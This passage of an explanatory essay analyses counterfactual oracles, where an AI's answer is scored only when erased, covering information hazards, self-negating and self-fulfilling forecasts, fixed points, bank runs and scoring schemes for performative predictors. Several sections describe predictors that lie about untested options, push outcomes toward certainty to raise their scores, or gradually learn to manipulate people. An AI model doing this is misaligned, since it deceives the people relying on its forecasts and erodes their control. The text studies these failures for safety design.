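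### Could reading the text hurt people?

Some texts do harm even if nobody misuses them. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If a letter with the news reaches her before she dies, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. An oracle that forecasts deaths or diagnoses could put many people in her position, including people who never asked. They might still have good reason to know, as the mother would if she wanted to change her will, but the possible harm is a reason to find out beforehand who wants the answer.

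The form of an answer can matter as much as its subject. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can trigger psychological processes that dry prose would not, and he cites studies linking media coverage of prominent suicides to further suicides. An oracle that predicts a news story will reproduce the story's style along with its facts. Images and video can affect people more directly. In 1997, a strobe effect in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to the hospital by ambulance, though none suffered known lasting damage. Someone who only wants to know whether an event will happen doesn't need a video of it.

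More speculative versions of this worry involve ideas too attractive to resist. When people discussed what might go wrong if GPT-N wrote about AI safety, one commenter imagined an essay on the theory of fun that illustrates its principles with a card game so enjoyable that researchers abandon their work to play it. Another example is an essay describing a form of meditation so easy and pleasant that people do nothing else. Nobody has shown that such a game or technique exists, but the examples point to a weakness in checking only for weapons, because an answer could also do harm by being too enjoyable.

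### Posts that people would have written anyway

The discussion of GPT-N began with one of the best-known suggestions for using a counterfactual oracle. In *Contest*, Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle to predict the n best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period if nobody saw its answer. After an erasure, a machine-learning model would compare the predicted posts with those that readers had voted to the top. Armstrong later judged Wei Dai's suggestions of this kind the most useful for a counterfactual oracle.

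Wei Dai argued that this could greatly accelerate safety research and still be safe because "it’s just showing us posts similar to what we would have written ourselves". The argument has some merit. If people would have published an idea next year anyway, reading it today only makes it available sooner. The people writing the posts also care about safety, which should rule out much dangerous material. But a hostile AI might write some of the posts, and even if people write all of them, the argument doesn't account for when the posts arrive or why their authors chose to release them.

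Suppose a researcher discovers a serious flaw in a widely used program. She tells its maker, who needs ten months to repair it, and she publishes a full description in month 12. In the unread world, her article doesn't help attackers because the flaw has already been repaired. If the oracle predicts her article today, people read it while every copy of the program is still vulnerable. The early warning may speed up the repair, but even if the maker finishes in month 4, attackers will have had four months with complete instructions, which they can use at once while the maker is still building the fix.

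The prediction also reproduces the researcher's words but not her decision about when to release them. She published because the flaw no longer existed, and she might have been horrified to see the same article appear a year earlier. Its eventual publication would show only that she found its release acceptable under the conditions she expected. The question writer should ask whether the author would still publish if she knew people would read the text today.

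This problem grows as the oracle forecasts further ahead. If it predicts next week's posts, researchers get them only a week early, and defenders lose at most a week of preparation. Posts from ten years ahead would be far more valuable, but the world might be far less ready for them. The argument that people would have written the posts anyway is therefore most convincing for short-range forecasts, which are also the least useful.

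The people who discussed GPT-N had more specific worries about such posts. In their example, GPT-N continues a series on how to audit the reasoning of machine-learning systems. One commenter noted that it might recommend looking for ten kinds of malicious activity and, in describing them, write something malicious itself. A post about human weaknesses could give the first team to build a very powerful AI extraordinarily persuasive reasons to keep its benefits for themselves. Deleting a harmful post might attract millions of readers to it, the kind of failed suppression Bostrom warns about.

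A post could also argue convincingly for a false conclusion, for example that research on safe AI is pointless because safe AI is impossible. The commenter who raised this suggested having GPT-N write a counterargument and checking whether the conclusion held up. Another commenter expected GPT-N to become very good at pleasing crowds, but someone replied that such models learn to predict text and aren't rewarded for readers' reactions. That reply is less reassuring for Wei Dai's version. His oracle wouldn't try to please anyone either, but its target is the posts that got the most votes, so it would learn whatever wins votes on the forum, whether that is insight or rhetoric.

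Predicted posts could also do harm more slowly if researchers use them to choose what to work on. Small errors in the posts could then shape the next round of research and gradually pull the field towards ideas that sound right. The commenter who described this feedback loop thought safety researchers were probably good enough at tracking the truth to avoid it, but was less sure they would manage if the predicted posts advanced one approach much faster than people could check it.

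## Checking whether readers' reactions make the prediction dangerously wrong

An answer that contains no dangerous information can still mislead its readers, because it describes a world where nobody reads it. The oracle's best answer to a numerical question is E(F | E), and how people react to reading it determines whether it is also right for them.

Let r(o) be the outcome in the read world when people read the answer o. This rule is the response function. If the outcome is uncertain, r(o) stands for its expected value, E(F | not E, o). Readers of the oracle's answer face an error of

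r(o) − o, with o = E(F | E).

For some questions the error is zero. No reader can change the date of an earthquake, so r(o) is the same for every answer. But the number of people the earthquake kills can depend on the answer, since readers can leave their homes.

A more accurate oracle doesn't reduce the error, because r(o) plays no part in the reward. Choosing erasures at random doesn't reduce it either. Random selection keeps the training episodes similar to the ones people use, but only up to the moment when the oracle answers. Readers react after that, so the same question with the same answer can have different outcomes depending on whether anyone reads it.

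### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small simulation in which a counterfactual oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, company i earns 26 − i, so company 1 earns 25 and company 26 earns nothing. If people read the prediction, investors and customers respond to it, and the company earns 70% of its unread profit F plus 60% of the prediction:

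r(o) = 0.7 × F + 0.6 × o

The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identifies the company, its output is a predicted profit, and it learns only from erased episodes.

Company 20 earns 6 if nobody reads a prediction, so a fully trained oracle predicts 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Announcing 7.8 instead would also be wrong, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. Only a prediction of 3 would leave the profit at 6.

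The size of the error follows from the same rule. Once the oracle has learned to predict F exactly, each company whose prediction people read earns 1.3 × F. The prediction is off by 0.3 × F, and the squared error is 0.09 × F². The squares of the unread profits, from 0 to 25, add up to 5,525, so their mean is 212.5. If all 26 companies are equally likely to come up, the expected squared error in the read world is

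0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1.

Armstrong and O'Rourke plot the oracle's squared error against the number of erased episodes. The error falls to zero on erased episodes but not on read ones, which agrees with the calculation. They give no number in the text for the level it reaches on read episodes. The figure of 19.1 follows from their rule, assuming a perfectly trained network. It corresponds to a typical error of about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 when nobody reads the prediction.

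An error of this size may not matter to the person who asked. If people read a prediction for every company, all the profits grow by the same 30%, and an investor looking for the most profitable company still picks company 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They introduce the term for low-bandwidth oracles, but it is a useful test here too. The simulation passes this test when people read all the predictions, but can fail it when they read only one. If they read only the prediction for company 2, that company earns 31.2 and overtakes company 1, which still earns 25. Any of companies 2 to 6 could take first place this way.

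Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the 0.7 and the 0.6 themselves, so their results don't show how strongly real readers react. In practice nobody has a formula for r(o). For each question, people see the outcome either with the answer read or with it erased. They could ask many similar questions and compare the average error in the two kinds of episode, but if one answer in 100 is erased, a thousand questions would give only about ten erased episodes.

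### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction can do good by prompting people to prevent what it predicts. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) traces academic interest in self-negating prophecies to the biblical story of Jonah, who predicted that the wicked city of Nineveh would be destroyed. The inhabitants heard him and repented, and the city survived. A counterfactual oracle would have made the same prediction, because nobody is warned or repents in the world where its answer goes unread. The response function maps the prediction "destroyed" to the outcome "saved", which is about as large an error as a forecast can have, but the inhabitants were better off for it.

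If people act on ten warnings from an oracle and none of the ten disasters happens, someone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will find that all ten were wrong, and may ignore the eleventh warning. The oracle's accuracy has to be checked in the erased episodes, where nobody acted on the forecasts, rather than in the ones people read. But if erasures are rare, there may be no erased warnings to check.

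People can also make a prediction less accurate just by using it as intended. One of Wei Dai's entries in *Contest* proposes asking a counterfactual oracle for the transcript of a future political debate, so that a candidate can prepare. The transcript predicts a debate in which the candidate has never seen it. Once the real candidate opens with a better line, the opponent replies differently, and the transcript becomes less and less reliable. Wei Dai would therefore ask for a new prediction after each round of preparation. Without one, the candidate may prepare for attacks that never come, which would be embarrassing but not disastrous.

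### Reassurances that cause what they rule out

Errors in the other direction are worse. Suppose a safety agency oversees 1,000 industrial sites and asks the oracle what share will fail next year. With normal inspections, 2% fail. The agency would keep inspecting as normal if the answer were erased, so the oracle answers 2%. The managers read this, decide the sites are in good shape, and halve the inspections. Now 5% of the sites fail, which is 50 sites instead of 20.

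The oracle's 2% forecast was correct for the unread world, where the inspections continued. The managers mistakenly took it to describe the sites alone, so they dropped the inspections, which were part of the reason the forecast was low.

The size of the error is a poor guide to the harm. Suppose the agency also has 1,000 older sites, of which 10% would fail with normal inspections. When the managers read the 10% forecast, they send the inspectors they freed to the older sites, and only 4% fail.

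| Sites | Forecast | Reaction | Failures if nobody reads | Failures after reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 newer | 2% | Inspections halved | 20 | 50 |
| 1,000 older | 10% | Inspections increased by half | 100 | 40 |

The forecast for the older sites is off by six percentage points, twice the error for the newer ones, but it prevents 60 failures. Total failures fall from 120 to 90. Moving the inspectors was a good decision overall, and managers who understood the response function might well have made it on purpose. They would also have expected the 50 failures at the newer sites and could have prepared for them.

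Before anyone reads a reassuring answer, the question writer should ask which precautions people took in the world where nobody read it, and which of those readers might drop. Inspections are easy to think of because somebody pays for them, but other precautions have no budget and nobody in charge of them. A forecast of few road deaths during a snowstorm may depend on most drivers staying at home, and a forecast that a bank will survive may depend on a worried regulator watching it.

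The question writer should also consider who else will see the number. The inspectors may know what 2% means, but the answer may also reach a finance department looking for savings.

Working out the worst case helps show how dangerous readers' reactions could be. If 12% of the newer sites would fail without inspections, dropping inspections could cause at most 100 extra failures. An agency that could tolerate that many can read the answer without much worry. But if a precaution is the only thing preventing an epidemic, the question writer should be much more careful about who hears that an epidemic is unlikely.

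### How people behave after an erasure

The unread world also differs from an ordinary one because people who were waiting for an answer know they didn't get it, and they may act on that. In the instructions for *Contest*, Armstrong suggests that entrants describe how the oracle's users should behave in the counterfactual case, because the oracle will predict the results of that behavior.

Suppose a river authority asks an oracle every week how many homes will flood. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the staff have no forecast, so they put up every barrier they own, and only 10 homes flood in a bad week. The oracle predicts this and answers 10. If the staff read that low number, they leave the barriers in the warehouse, and 200 homes flood.

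If the staff were firmly committed to doing nothing after an erasure, the oracle would answer 200, they would put up the barriers, and 10 homes would flood. With one erasure in 100, the cautious policy leads to an average of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 200, or about 198 flooded homes in a bad week, compared with about 12 under the policy of doing nothing. The comparison assumes that the staff trust the forecast, and few authorities would be willing to leave their barriers in storage when the oracle's answer is missing. Still, the more carefully people protect themselves after an erasure, the more reassuring the answers they read will be.

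Some of the contest suggestions would make behavior after an erasure very unusual. One commenter proposed "erasure insurance", which would compensate clients for a missing answer so that people could afford to use oracles less for a while. Another wanted enough insurance to influence physics experiments anywhere in the world. Such policies would be cheap because erasures are rare. If the probability of erasure is 1 in 1,000, a fair premium for a $10 million payout is only $10,000 per question. But if an insured research team asks what it will achieve next year, the oracle will describe a team that has just received $10 million and put its oracles away, which won't be true of the team that reads the answer.

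Another entry avoids the problem by keeping the erasure secret. People choose a list of possible messages, and the oracle picks one and a time to send it. If no erasure happens, a machine delivers the message at that time. If an erasure happens, nobody receives anything, and at the end of the episode people enter the message they wish they had received and when they wish it had arrived. The oracle scores well if it picked the same message and a time close to the one they entered.

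Until the chosen time, people hear nothing in either case, so they can't tell whether an erasure has happened and have no reason to behave differently. The entry suggests using this as an alarm for a research program that goes off when further work would become useless or dangerous. The researchers keep whatever they have learned up to that point, whereas a warning on the first day might have changed the whole course of the program. The alarm works only if, by the end of the episode, the researchers can recognize dangerous results and can still report them to the oracle.

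### Disasters that destroy the scoring machine

In his entry "Plagiarize the future", Wei Dai proposes asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the articles in a newspaper, journal or other publication. Among other things, this could help people prepare for disasters. He warns in *Contest* that the oracle won't predict any disaster severe enough to disable it or the mechanism that scores it, so its answers might give "a false sense of security". He gives a similar warning about "Pre-crime", in which the oracle predicts crimes so that the police can prevent them. The crimes it would miss include attacks on the oracle and some that could threaten humanity, such as the release of an unauthorized AI.

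This error doesn't depend on readers at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster, and the scoring machine survives 20% of disasters and always survives if there isn't one. People ask for the probability of a disaster. The outcome counts as 1 if a disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the machine uses squared error. There are three possibilities after an erasure:

- With probability 0.90 there is no disaster, and a report of q scores −q².
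- With probability 0.02 there is a disaster and the machine survives, so the report scores −(1 − q)².
- With probability 0.08 the disaster destroys the machine, and the oracle gets nothing, whatever it reported.

The third case drops out of the calculation for the same reason that the read world does. The oracle chooses q to maximize

−[0.90 × q² + 0.02 × (1 − q)²],

and the best choice is the probability of a disaster given that the machine survives:

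q = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%.

An oracle that reported the true figure of 10% would have a lower expected score (−0.0252) than one that reported 2.2% (−0.0196). The scoring rule is still proper, but it elicits the oracle's expectation only for cases where someone or something is left to score the prediction.

The answer becomes more reassuring as the disaster becomes more destructive. With the true risk fixed at 10%, the best-scoring report changes like this:

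| Share of disasters that the machine survives | Best-scoring report |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 0% |

Hardening the machine helps only if its source of information also survives. If a war stops the newspaper from appearing and the machine skips the episode because it has nothing to compare its prediction with, the calculation is the same as if a bomb had hit the machine.

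Readers who know the survival share s can calculate the true risk from the reported risk q as q / [q + s × (1 − q)], which turns 2.2% back into 10% when s is 0.2. But the result is very sensitive to s, which is hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened. Readers who think the machine would survive half of all disasters will put the risk at about 4%, while those who think it would survive one in 50 will put it at about 53%. If the machine never survives, the report is zero whatever the risk, so readers can't recover the true risk from it.

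### A provisional reward for predicting an attack

One commenter on "Pre-crime" suggested in *Contest* that the oracle be rewarded in advance. Immediately after the erasure, the machine gives the oracle the reward that would be correct if an attack were going to happen. Later, if the machine is still working and no attack has come, it adjusts the reward to the correct amount. If an attack destroys the machine, the oracle keeps the reward for having predicted an attack.

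With the same numbers as before, the oracle now maximizes −[0.90 × q² + 0.10 × (1 − q)²], because the reward for predicting an attack stands in all 10% of cases where one happens. Its best report is the true probability, 10%. The oracle would overstate the risk if the machine could also break down for reasons unrelated to an attack. If the machine fails 5% of the time when there is no attack, the provisional reward stands in another 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 of cases, and the best report rises to 14.5%, which most people would prefer to 2.2%.

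A commenter in the thread accepts that this might work if engineers could program the oracle directly to care about its reward, but objects that a system built by machine learning would still learn not to predict successful attacks, because the only oracles left are those that weren't rewarded for such predictions.

Suppose 1,000 separate oracles each go through one erased episode. In 900 cases there is no attack, in 20 an attack fails to destroy the system, and in 80 it succeeds. Those 80 oracles receive a generous provisional reward and are then destroyed, along with anything the reward taught them. People can consult only the remaining 920, of which 20 were attacked, so training on the survivors' episodes leads back to an attack rate of 20/920, or 2.2%. The provisional reward corrects the incentive of an oracle that reasons about its future, but an oracle that learns from past episodes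 still has no training data from the 80 destroyed systems.

The same reply describes a partial remedy. If attacks sometimes fail, the oracle will predict failed attacks, and people can treat such a prediction as a warning, though they would have to interpret it carefully. Suppose someone is certain to attack the oracle next week and has an 80% chance of destroying it. Every surviving record of that week contains a failed attack, so the oracle will predict with complete confidence that there will be an attack and that it will fail. Guards who take this literally might leave their posts, even though the attack is likely to succeed.

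Another suggestion in the thread is to get information from the missing cases. After an erasure, people randomly choose how much to spend on defending the oracle that week, and they ask the oracle to predict the result. Suppose they toss a coin to choose between a light guard and a heavy one. If no attack is coming, the oracle gives each a probability of 50%. Now suppose an attack is coming that the machine would survive 20% of the time with a light guard and always with a heavy one. Then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of erasures lead to a scored case with a light guard, and 50% lead to one with a heavy guard. The oracle therefore gives the light guard a probability of 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Readers can see from the shift that a heavy guard makes survival five times as likely, and they can pay for one.

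This works only if people really leave the defense to a coin toss after an erasure, even if they have other reasons to expect an attack. The method also detects only dangers that the extra guards would reduce. If a disaster would destroy the machine just as often with or without the extra guards, the oracle's answer stays at 50%, as it would in a week with no danger.

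## Checking whether acting on the answer brings about a bad outcome

A forecast can also do harm by coming true, as when a predicted bankruptcy frightens investors and ruins the company. Such a forecast is accurate once people have read it and reacted, which makes it a fixed point. In terms of the response function r, a fixed point is an answer o* for which

r(o*) = o*.

Such an answer is accurate for its readers, but the outcome may still be terrible. A response function can have one fixed point, several, or none.

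A counterfactual oracle doesn't look for fixed points, because it gets no reward when people read its answer. Its answer can still be a fixed point by coincidence, for example if the company would have failed anyway. The answer can also start a series of reactions that ends at a fixed point, so the question writer needs to know where those reactions might lead.

### Asking the same question every week

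For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast, the rule from the simulation of 26 companies is r(o) = 4.2 + 0.6 × o. Its only fixed point is 10.5.

Suppose people ask the oracle for this year's profit, publish the answer, and ask again a week later. The first answer is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. In the second episode, an erasure would hide only the new answer. Investors would still remember the first one, so the company would earn 7.8 in the new unread world, and the oracle gives that as its second answer. If investors always follow the latest forecast, the series continues like this:

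| Question | Oracle's answer | Profit once people read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 7.8 |
| Second | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| Third | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| Fourth | 9.53 | 9.92 |

Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5, and the tenth answer is about 10.45. Every answer is correct for the world where nobody reads it, but the oracle's earlier answers influence that world more each round.

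The end of the series is much harder to predict than the first step. If investors reacted a little more strongly, with 0.9 instead of 0.6, the first forecast would be off by 3.6 rather than 1.8, but the fixed point would move from 10.5 to 42. With any number above 1, the answers would grow without limit.

### A forecast that starts a bank run

A response function with several fixed points is more dangerous. In an invented example, a bank is rumored to have made bad loans, and people ask the oracle what share of the bank's deposits customers will withdraw over the next three months. If nobody reads the answer, nervous customers gradually withdraw 30%, and the bank sells assets in time to pay them all. But it only has enough cash to pay out 25% at once.

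If customers read a forecast below 25%, they conclude that the bank can pay, and they ignore the rumor. If they read a higher one, they fear that latecomers will get nothing, and everyone who can reach a branch goes there immediately.

| Published forecast | Withdrawals |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30%, spread over three months |
| Below 25% | 5% |
| Above 25% | 90%, within days |

The fixed points are 5% and 90%, with a tipping point at 25%. The oracle correctly answers 30%, somebody publishes that answer, and customers withdraw 90%. If people ask again during the run, the oracle answers 90%, which is now accurate whether or not anyone reads it.

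Improving the oracle's accuracy can't remove this danger, but errors can add to it. If the true unread figure is 24%, an oracle that overestimates it by two percentage points answers 26% and causes a run that the correct answer would have prevented.

Before asking, the question writer can take each plausible answer and consider what would happen if everyone who might see it believed it and acted on it. The writer can then treat the result as the new answer and repeat the check until the result stops changing. Even rough guesses about readers' reactions may show that two similar answers lead to very different outcomes. If one of those outcomes is unacceptable, the choice of readers matters as much as the wording. For example, a central bank that read the 30% forecast in private could have lent the bank cash.

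### How real readers react

Banks can have a similar effect on individual borrowers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on "performative" predictions, which influence their own outcomes, describes a loan applicant whom a model rates as a high risk. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can cause the default that the model predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the same concern about medicine. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients may die because they didn't get it, and the model will appear accurate.

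In an essay on capital markets, Levmore considers an investor as influential as Warren Buffett. Suppose Buffett buys a company's shares at $30 and his purchase pushes the price to $33. Others then buy because he did, so the price rises further and his judgment looks right. If the company's earnings disappoint, the effect is temporary.

His influence can also work the other way. Suppose Buffett announces that private equity, which invests in companies that aren't traded on a stock exchange, is overvalued. Investors withdraw their money and the value of private equity firms falls, as he predicted. But with less money to spend, these firms buy only the most promising companies, and their returns eventually rise. The same forecast is self-fulfilling for next month's prices and self-negating for returns several years later, so its effect depends on which date the question asks about. Levmore admits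 that this account is hard to test against market data.

People can make even an arbitrary prediction more accurate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose five times between taking one box and taking two. After each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI made the same prediction every time, whatever they chose. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because participants changed their behavior, though an observer might have thought the AI was improving. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. Readers don't simply do whatever a forecast suggests, so the question writer has to consider the particular forecast and who will read it.

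### The perverse donor

Armstrong argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. He imagines a donor who has written a charity a check for £1,000,000 and could give anything up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict how much it will receive. Whatever the charity predicts, the donor writes a new check for £1 less. The donor can't give less than nothing, so the only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing if it makes that prediction. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

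Neither result depends on the original £1,000,000 or on the size of the change. Even if the donor subtracts just a penny, the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor is also a regulator who can fine the charity, the only accurate prediction is the largest possible fine. Each reaction is tiny, but the fixed point gets worse without limit as the range of possible outcomes widens.

There may also be no accurate prediction. Suppose the donor adds £1 to any request up to £1,999,999 but gives nothing to a charity that asks for more. Every prediction is then wrong. An accurate prediction, or fixed point, is certain to exist only under conditions such as a continuous response function with outcomes in a closed range.

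An oracle scored after the donor reacts would correctly answer £0. A counterfactual oracle would answer £1,000,000, the amount on the check if nobody makes a prediction, and the charity would receive £999,999, so reading the answer once would cost the charity £1. If the charity kept asking and passing on the new answer, it would lose everything after a million rounds, or after ten if the donor subtracted £100,000 each time instead of £1.

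Armstrong accepts that few donors behave like this, since people usually decide what to donate for reasons that a forecast doesn't affect. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks for next year's profit. If the answer is zero, she may close the company, which makes the prediction true. If the answer is $10 million, she may cancel every project except the one gamble that could earn so much. In his most exotic example, the predicted profit is £192,116,518,914.20. Converting the digits to letters, with 19 as S and 21 as U, spells "SUPERINT", which the owner takes as advice to build a superintelligence that then earns exactly that amount.

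A counterfactual oracle has no reason to search for such a number, so the exotic cases mostly don't apply to it, but the ordinary ones do. If it answers zero, the company's expected profit is zero in the world where nobody reads the answer, but this may mean an even chance of earning or losing $500,000. If the owner reads the answer and closes the company, the profit is exactly zero, as forecast, and nobody finds out whether the company would have earned the $500,000.

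### Predictors that get their score after people read the answer

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without the erasure, the score generally doesn't lead the predictor to a fixed point, where readers could at least rely on the answer. A more certain outcome also raises the score, so the predictor will give up some accuracy to get one.

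Suppose the probability of a strike is 0.7 + 0.2 × o once people have read a forecast of o. A forecast of 87.5% is a fixed point, and its expected score under squared error is −0.109. A forecast of 100% raises the true probability only to 90%, but its expected score is higher, at −0.100. The predictor therefore does best by forecasting a strike with certainty.

The error here is ten percentage points, the most that their bound allows. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most α points, their result for squared error and two outcomes implies that the best-scoring forecast is off by at most α/2. In their simulations, errors reach this bound for values of α up to 0.5.

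Oesterheld and colleagues have a bank-run example of their own, in which o is the predicted probability of a run and the actual probability is

r(o) = o − 1.5 × (o − 0.1)(o − 0.6)(o − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying squared error to this function gives the following scores:

| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
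| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

A predictor limited to fixed points would score equally well by predicting a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run. An unrestricted predictor scores best by forecasting a run with certainty. That forecast makes a run very likely but not certain, so it is still inaccurate.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. With two possible outcomes, a carefully chosen rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the rewards for accuracy become very uneven. A human forecaster might get millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. If smooth response functions are drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring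 forecast is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

To see how large the errors might be, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes and solved 948 of them. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. Large errors are therefore common in a toy model, but the experiment did not measure how strongly real readers react.

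### Making predictors compete

Some response functions have no fixed point, meaning that no forecast is accurate once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because it triggers the extra care, and any forecast of 70% or lower is too low because it doesn't. A predictor scored after doctors read its forecast does best by reporting exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care. These patients then go without the extra care, and 90 out of 100 die instead of 20.

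A counterfactual oracle does much better here. If the unit gives ordinary care after an erasure, the oracle answers 90%, the doctors provide extra care, and 20 patients die. But if the unit gives everyone extra care after an erasure as a precaution, the oracle answers 20%, and doctors who follow the rule withhold the extra care.

The doctors could instead ask for a separate forecast for each treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of climate forecasts that predict temperatures under several levels of pollution. Each forecast already assumes a particular reaction, so the reaction can't make it wrong. But a single predictor can gain by lying about the treatment that the doctors won't choose. If the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the predictor can report the 90% correctly and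 falsely predict 95% with extra care. The doctors then withhold the care, so nobody tests the false forecast. The predictor can expect a better score this way because a 90% risk is easier to score well on than a 20% risk.

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and give each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Suppose predictor A honestly reports 90% and 20%, while predictor B reports 90% and 95%. The doctors choose extra care because A's 20% is the best forecast from either predictor. Under squared error, A's expected score is −0.16 and B's is −0.7225, so A gains 0.5625 and B loses the same amount. If both lied in the same way, each would get zero, and either could gain 0.5625 by telling the truth.

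Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this competition, the decision maker takes the action they most prefer and every predictor is honest about it. Predictors gain nothing by making the outcome more certain, because this helps their rivals just as much. In a toy environment, training with the competitive score improved both accuracy and decisions and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

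The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and have reached an equilibrium. Predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about the rejected actions. A decision rule that fully rewards this honesty also requires doctors to act on any disagreement between predictors, so a little noise can lead doctors to choose a bad treatment. People read the answers before scoring them, so a predictor could still gain from an answer that persuaded somebody to falsify the scores. Competition addresses a different weakness from erasure and doesn't replace erasure's protection against this kind of persuasion.

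### How fixed points return

The counterfactual oracle avoids these incentives, but ordinary ways of using it can bring fixed points back. The table shows what it would answer about the company that earns 6 without a forecast, if one answer in 100 is erased:

| How people use the oracle | Its answer |
| --- | --- |
| They ask once and hide every forecast after an erasure | 6 |
| They publish each answer and ask ten times | 10.45 |
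| They ask a second oracle after an erasure | 7.78 |
| They keep asking new oracles until they can read an answer | 10.5 |
| Two groups use separate oracles with separate erasures | 10.39 |
| They train it on profits that followed published answers | 10.5 |

With a second oracle in reserve, the first one predicts what will happen after its own erasure. In 99 cases out of 100, people read the second oracle's answer of 6 and the company earns 7.8. In the remaining case, nobody reads anything and the company earns 6. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. A third oracle would raise it to 8.86. A reserve oracle doesn't always cause trouble. If a student will pass her exam unless somebody tells her she will fail, both oracles predict a pass. But people would need to know the response function to be sure their own case is like this.

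Two groups can get almost the same result as unlimited asking without meaning to. When one group's answer is erased, the other group's is nearly always public. If investors follow whatever forecast they see, each oracle's best answer is

o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6 × o) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives 10.39.

Training on read episodes is an easy mistake because they produce most of the data. Armstrong simulated a predictor that ignored its own influence and always output the average of the outcomes so far. Its answers could range from −5 to 5, and the response function had fixed points at −2 and 4. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, the predictor settled at 4, where outcomes varied so much that the average squared error was 16. In the rest, it got stuck at −5, with an error of 9. Its errors had been smaller while it was learning. A counterfactual oracle, trained only on the one step in ten whose answer was erased,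 quickly settled at 1, the correct average for the unread world.

Other work also finds that retraining can lead to bad outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods that look for a stable prediction converge to the prediction with the greatest expected loss. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) proposes training predictors on counterfactual outcomes, which avoids the need for retraining under reasonable conditions. The erasure scheme follows the same principle, as long as its training data come only from erased episodes.

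An oracle's model of the world can also lead it to a fixed point, as John Maxwell describes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. Suppose an oracle forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. The oracle has information that an important official will consult another predictor, which has always been right. A story in which that predictor is wrong seems implausible, so the oracle revises that predictor's forecast to match the outcome. But the official in the story reacts to the new forecast, which changes the outcome again. The revisions stop when the forecast in the story comes true. This could happen even if the oracle has no information about itself.

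When a commenter asked Maxwell to explain the argument in more detail, he realized that the search might not find a fixed point, because a revision that fixes one part of the story may spoil another. He still thought a fixed point would be among the most plausible stories, so a good search method would tend to find it. Erasing the oracle's own answer doesn't prevent this, since the official can still consult the other predictor.

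### Convergence without anyone steering

Engineers normally collect data while machine-learning systems are in use, then choose the model that predicts those data best. Christiano agrees that this procedure converges to a fixed point, but doubts that convergence is bad in itself. He wants to get useful work from machine learning without introducing powerful optimization that works against people. A model chosen to fit existing data isn't searching for ways to change what happens next.

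The predictor predicts a bank run with certainty because the run improves its score, and a more capable version would find more effective ways to make the world predictable. An oracle that people consult every week doesn't favor predictable outcomes, and its answers shift with readers' reactions. This makes the superintelligence example far less likely. The bank's customers are still harmed, though, because a published forecast of 30% causes the run even if nothing in the system is optimizing for one.

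People's reactions may also supply some of the optimization that the oracle lacks. Another participant in these discussions imagines someone who often does whatever a system predicts, if they can see how. The predictions that work best as suggestions come true most often, so a system that learns from the results makes more of them, and the person's behavior becomes more regular. Together, the person and the system act like an optimizer. Armstrong similarly fears that a predictor could gradually learn to manipulate people through small, ordinary effects on their behavior.

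Both worries are about systems that learn from answers people have read. A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased episodes, so it can't directly observe how people respond to the answer it has just given. But if people consult it every week, it can still see in an erased week how they are responding to answers from earlier weeks. The oracle can learn a good deal about its influence this way, although its reward gives it no reason to use that knowledge.

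## Checking who would have written the predicted text

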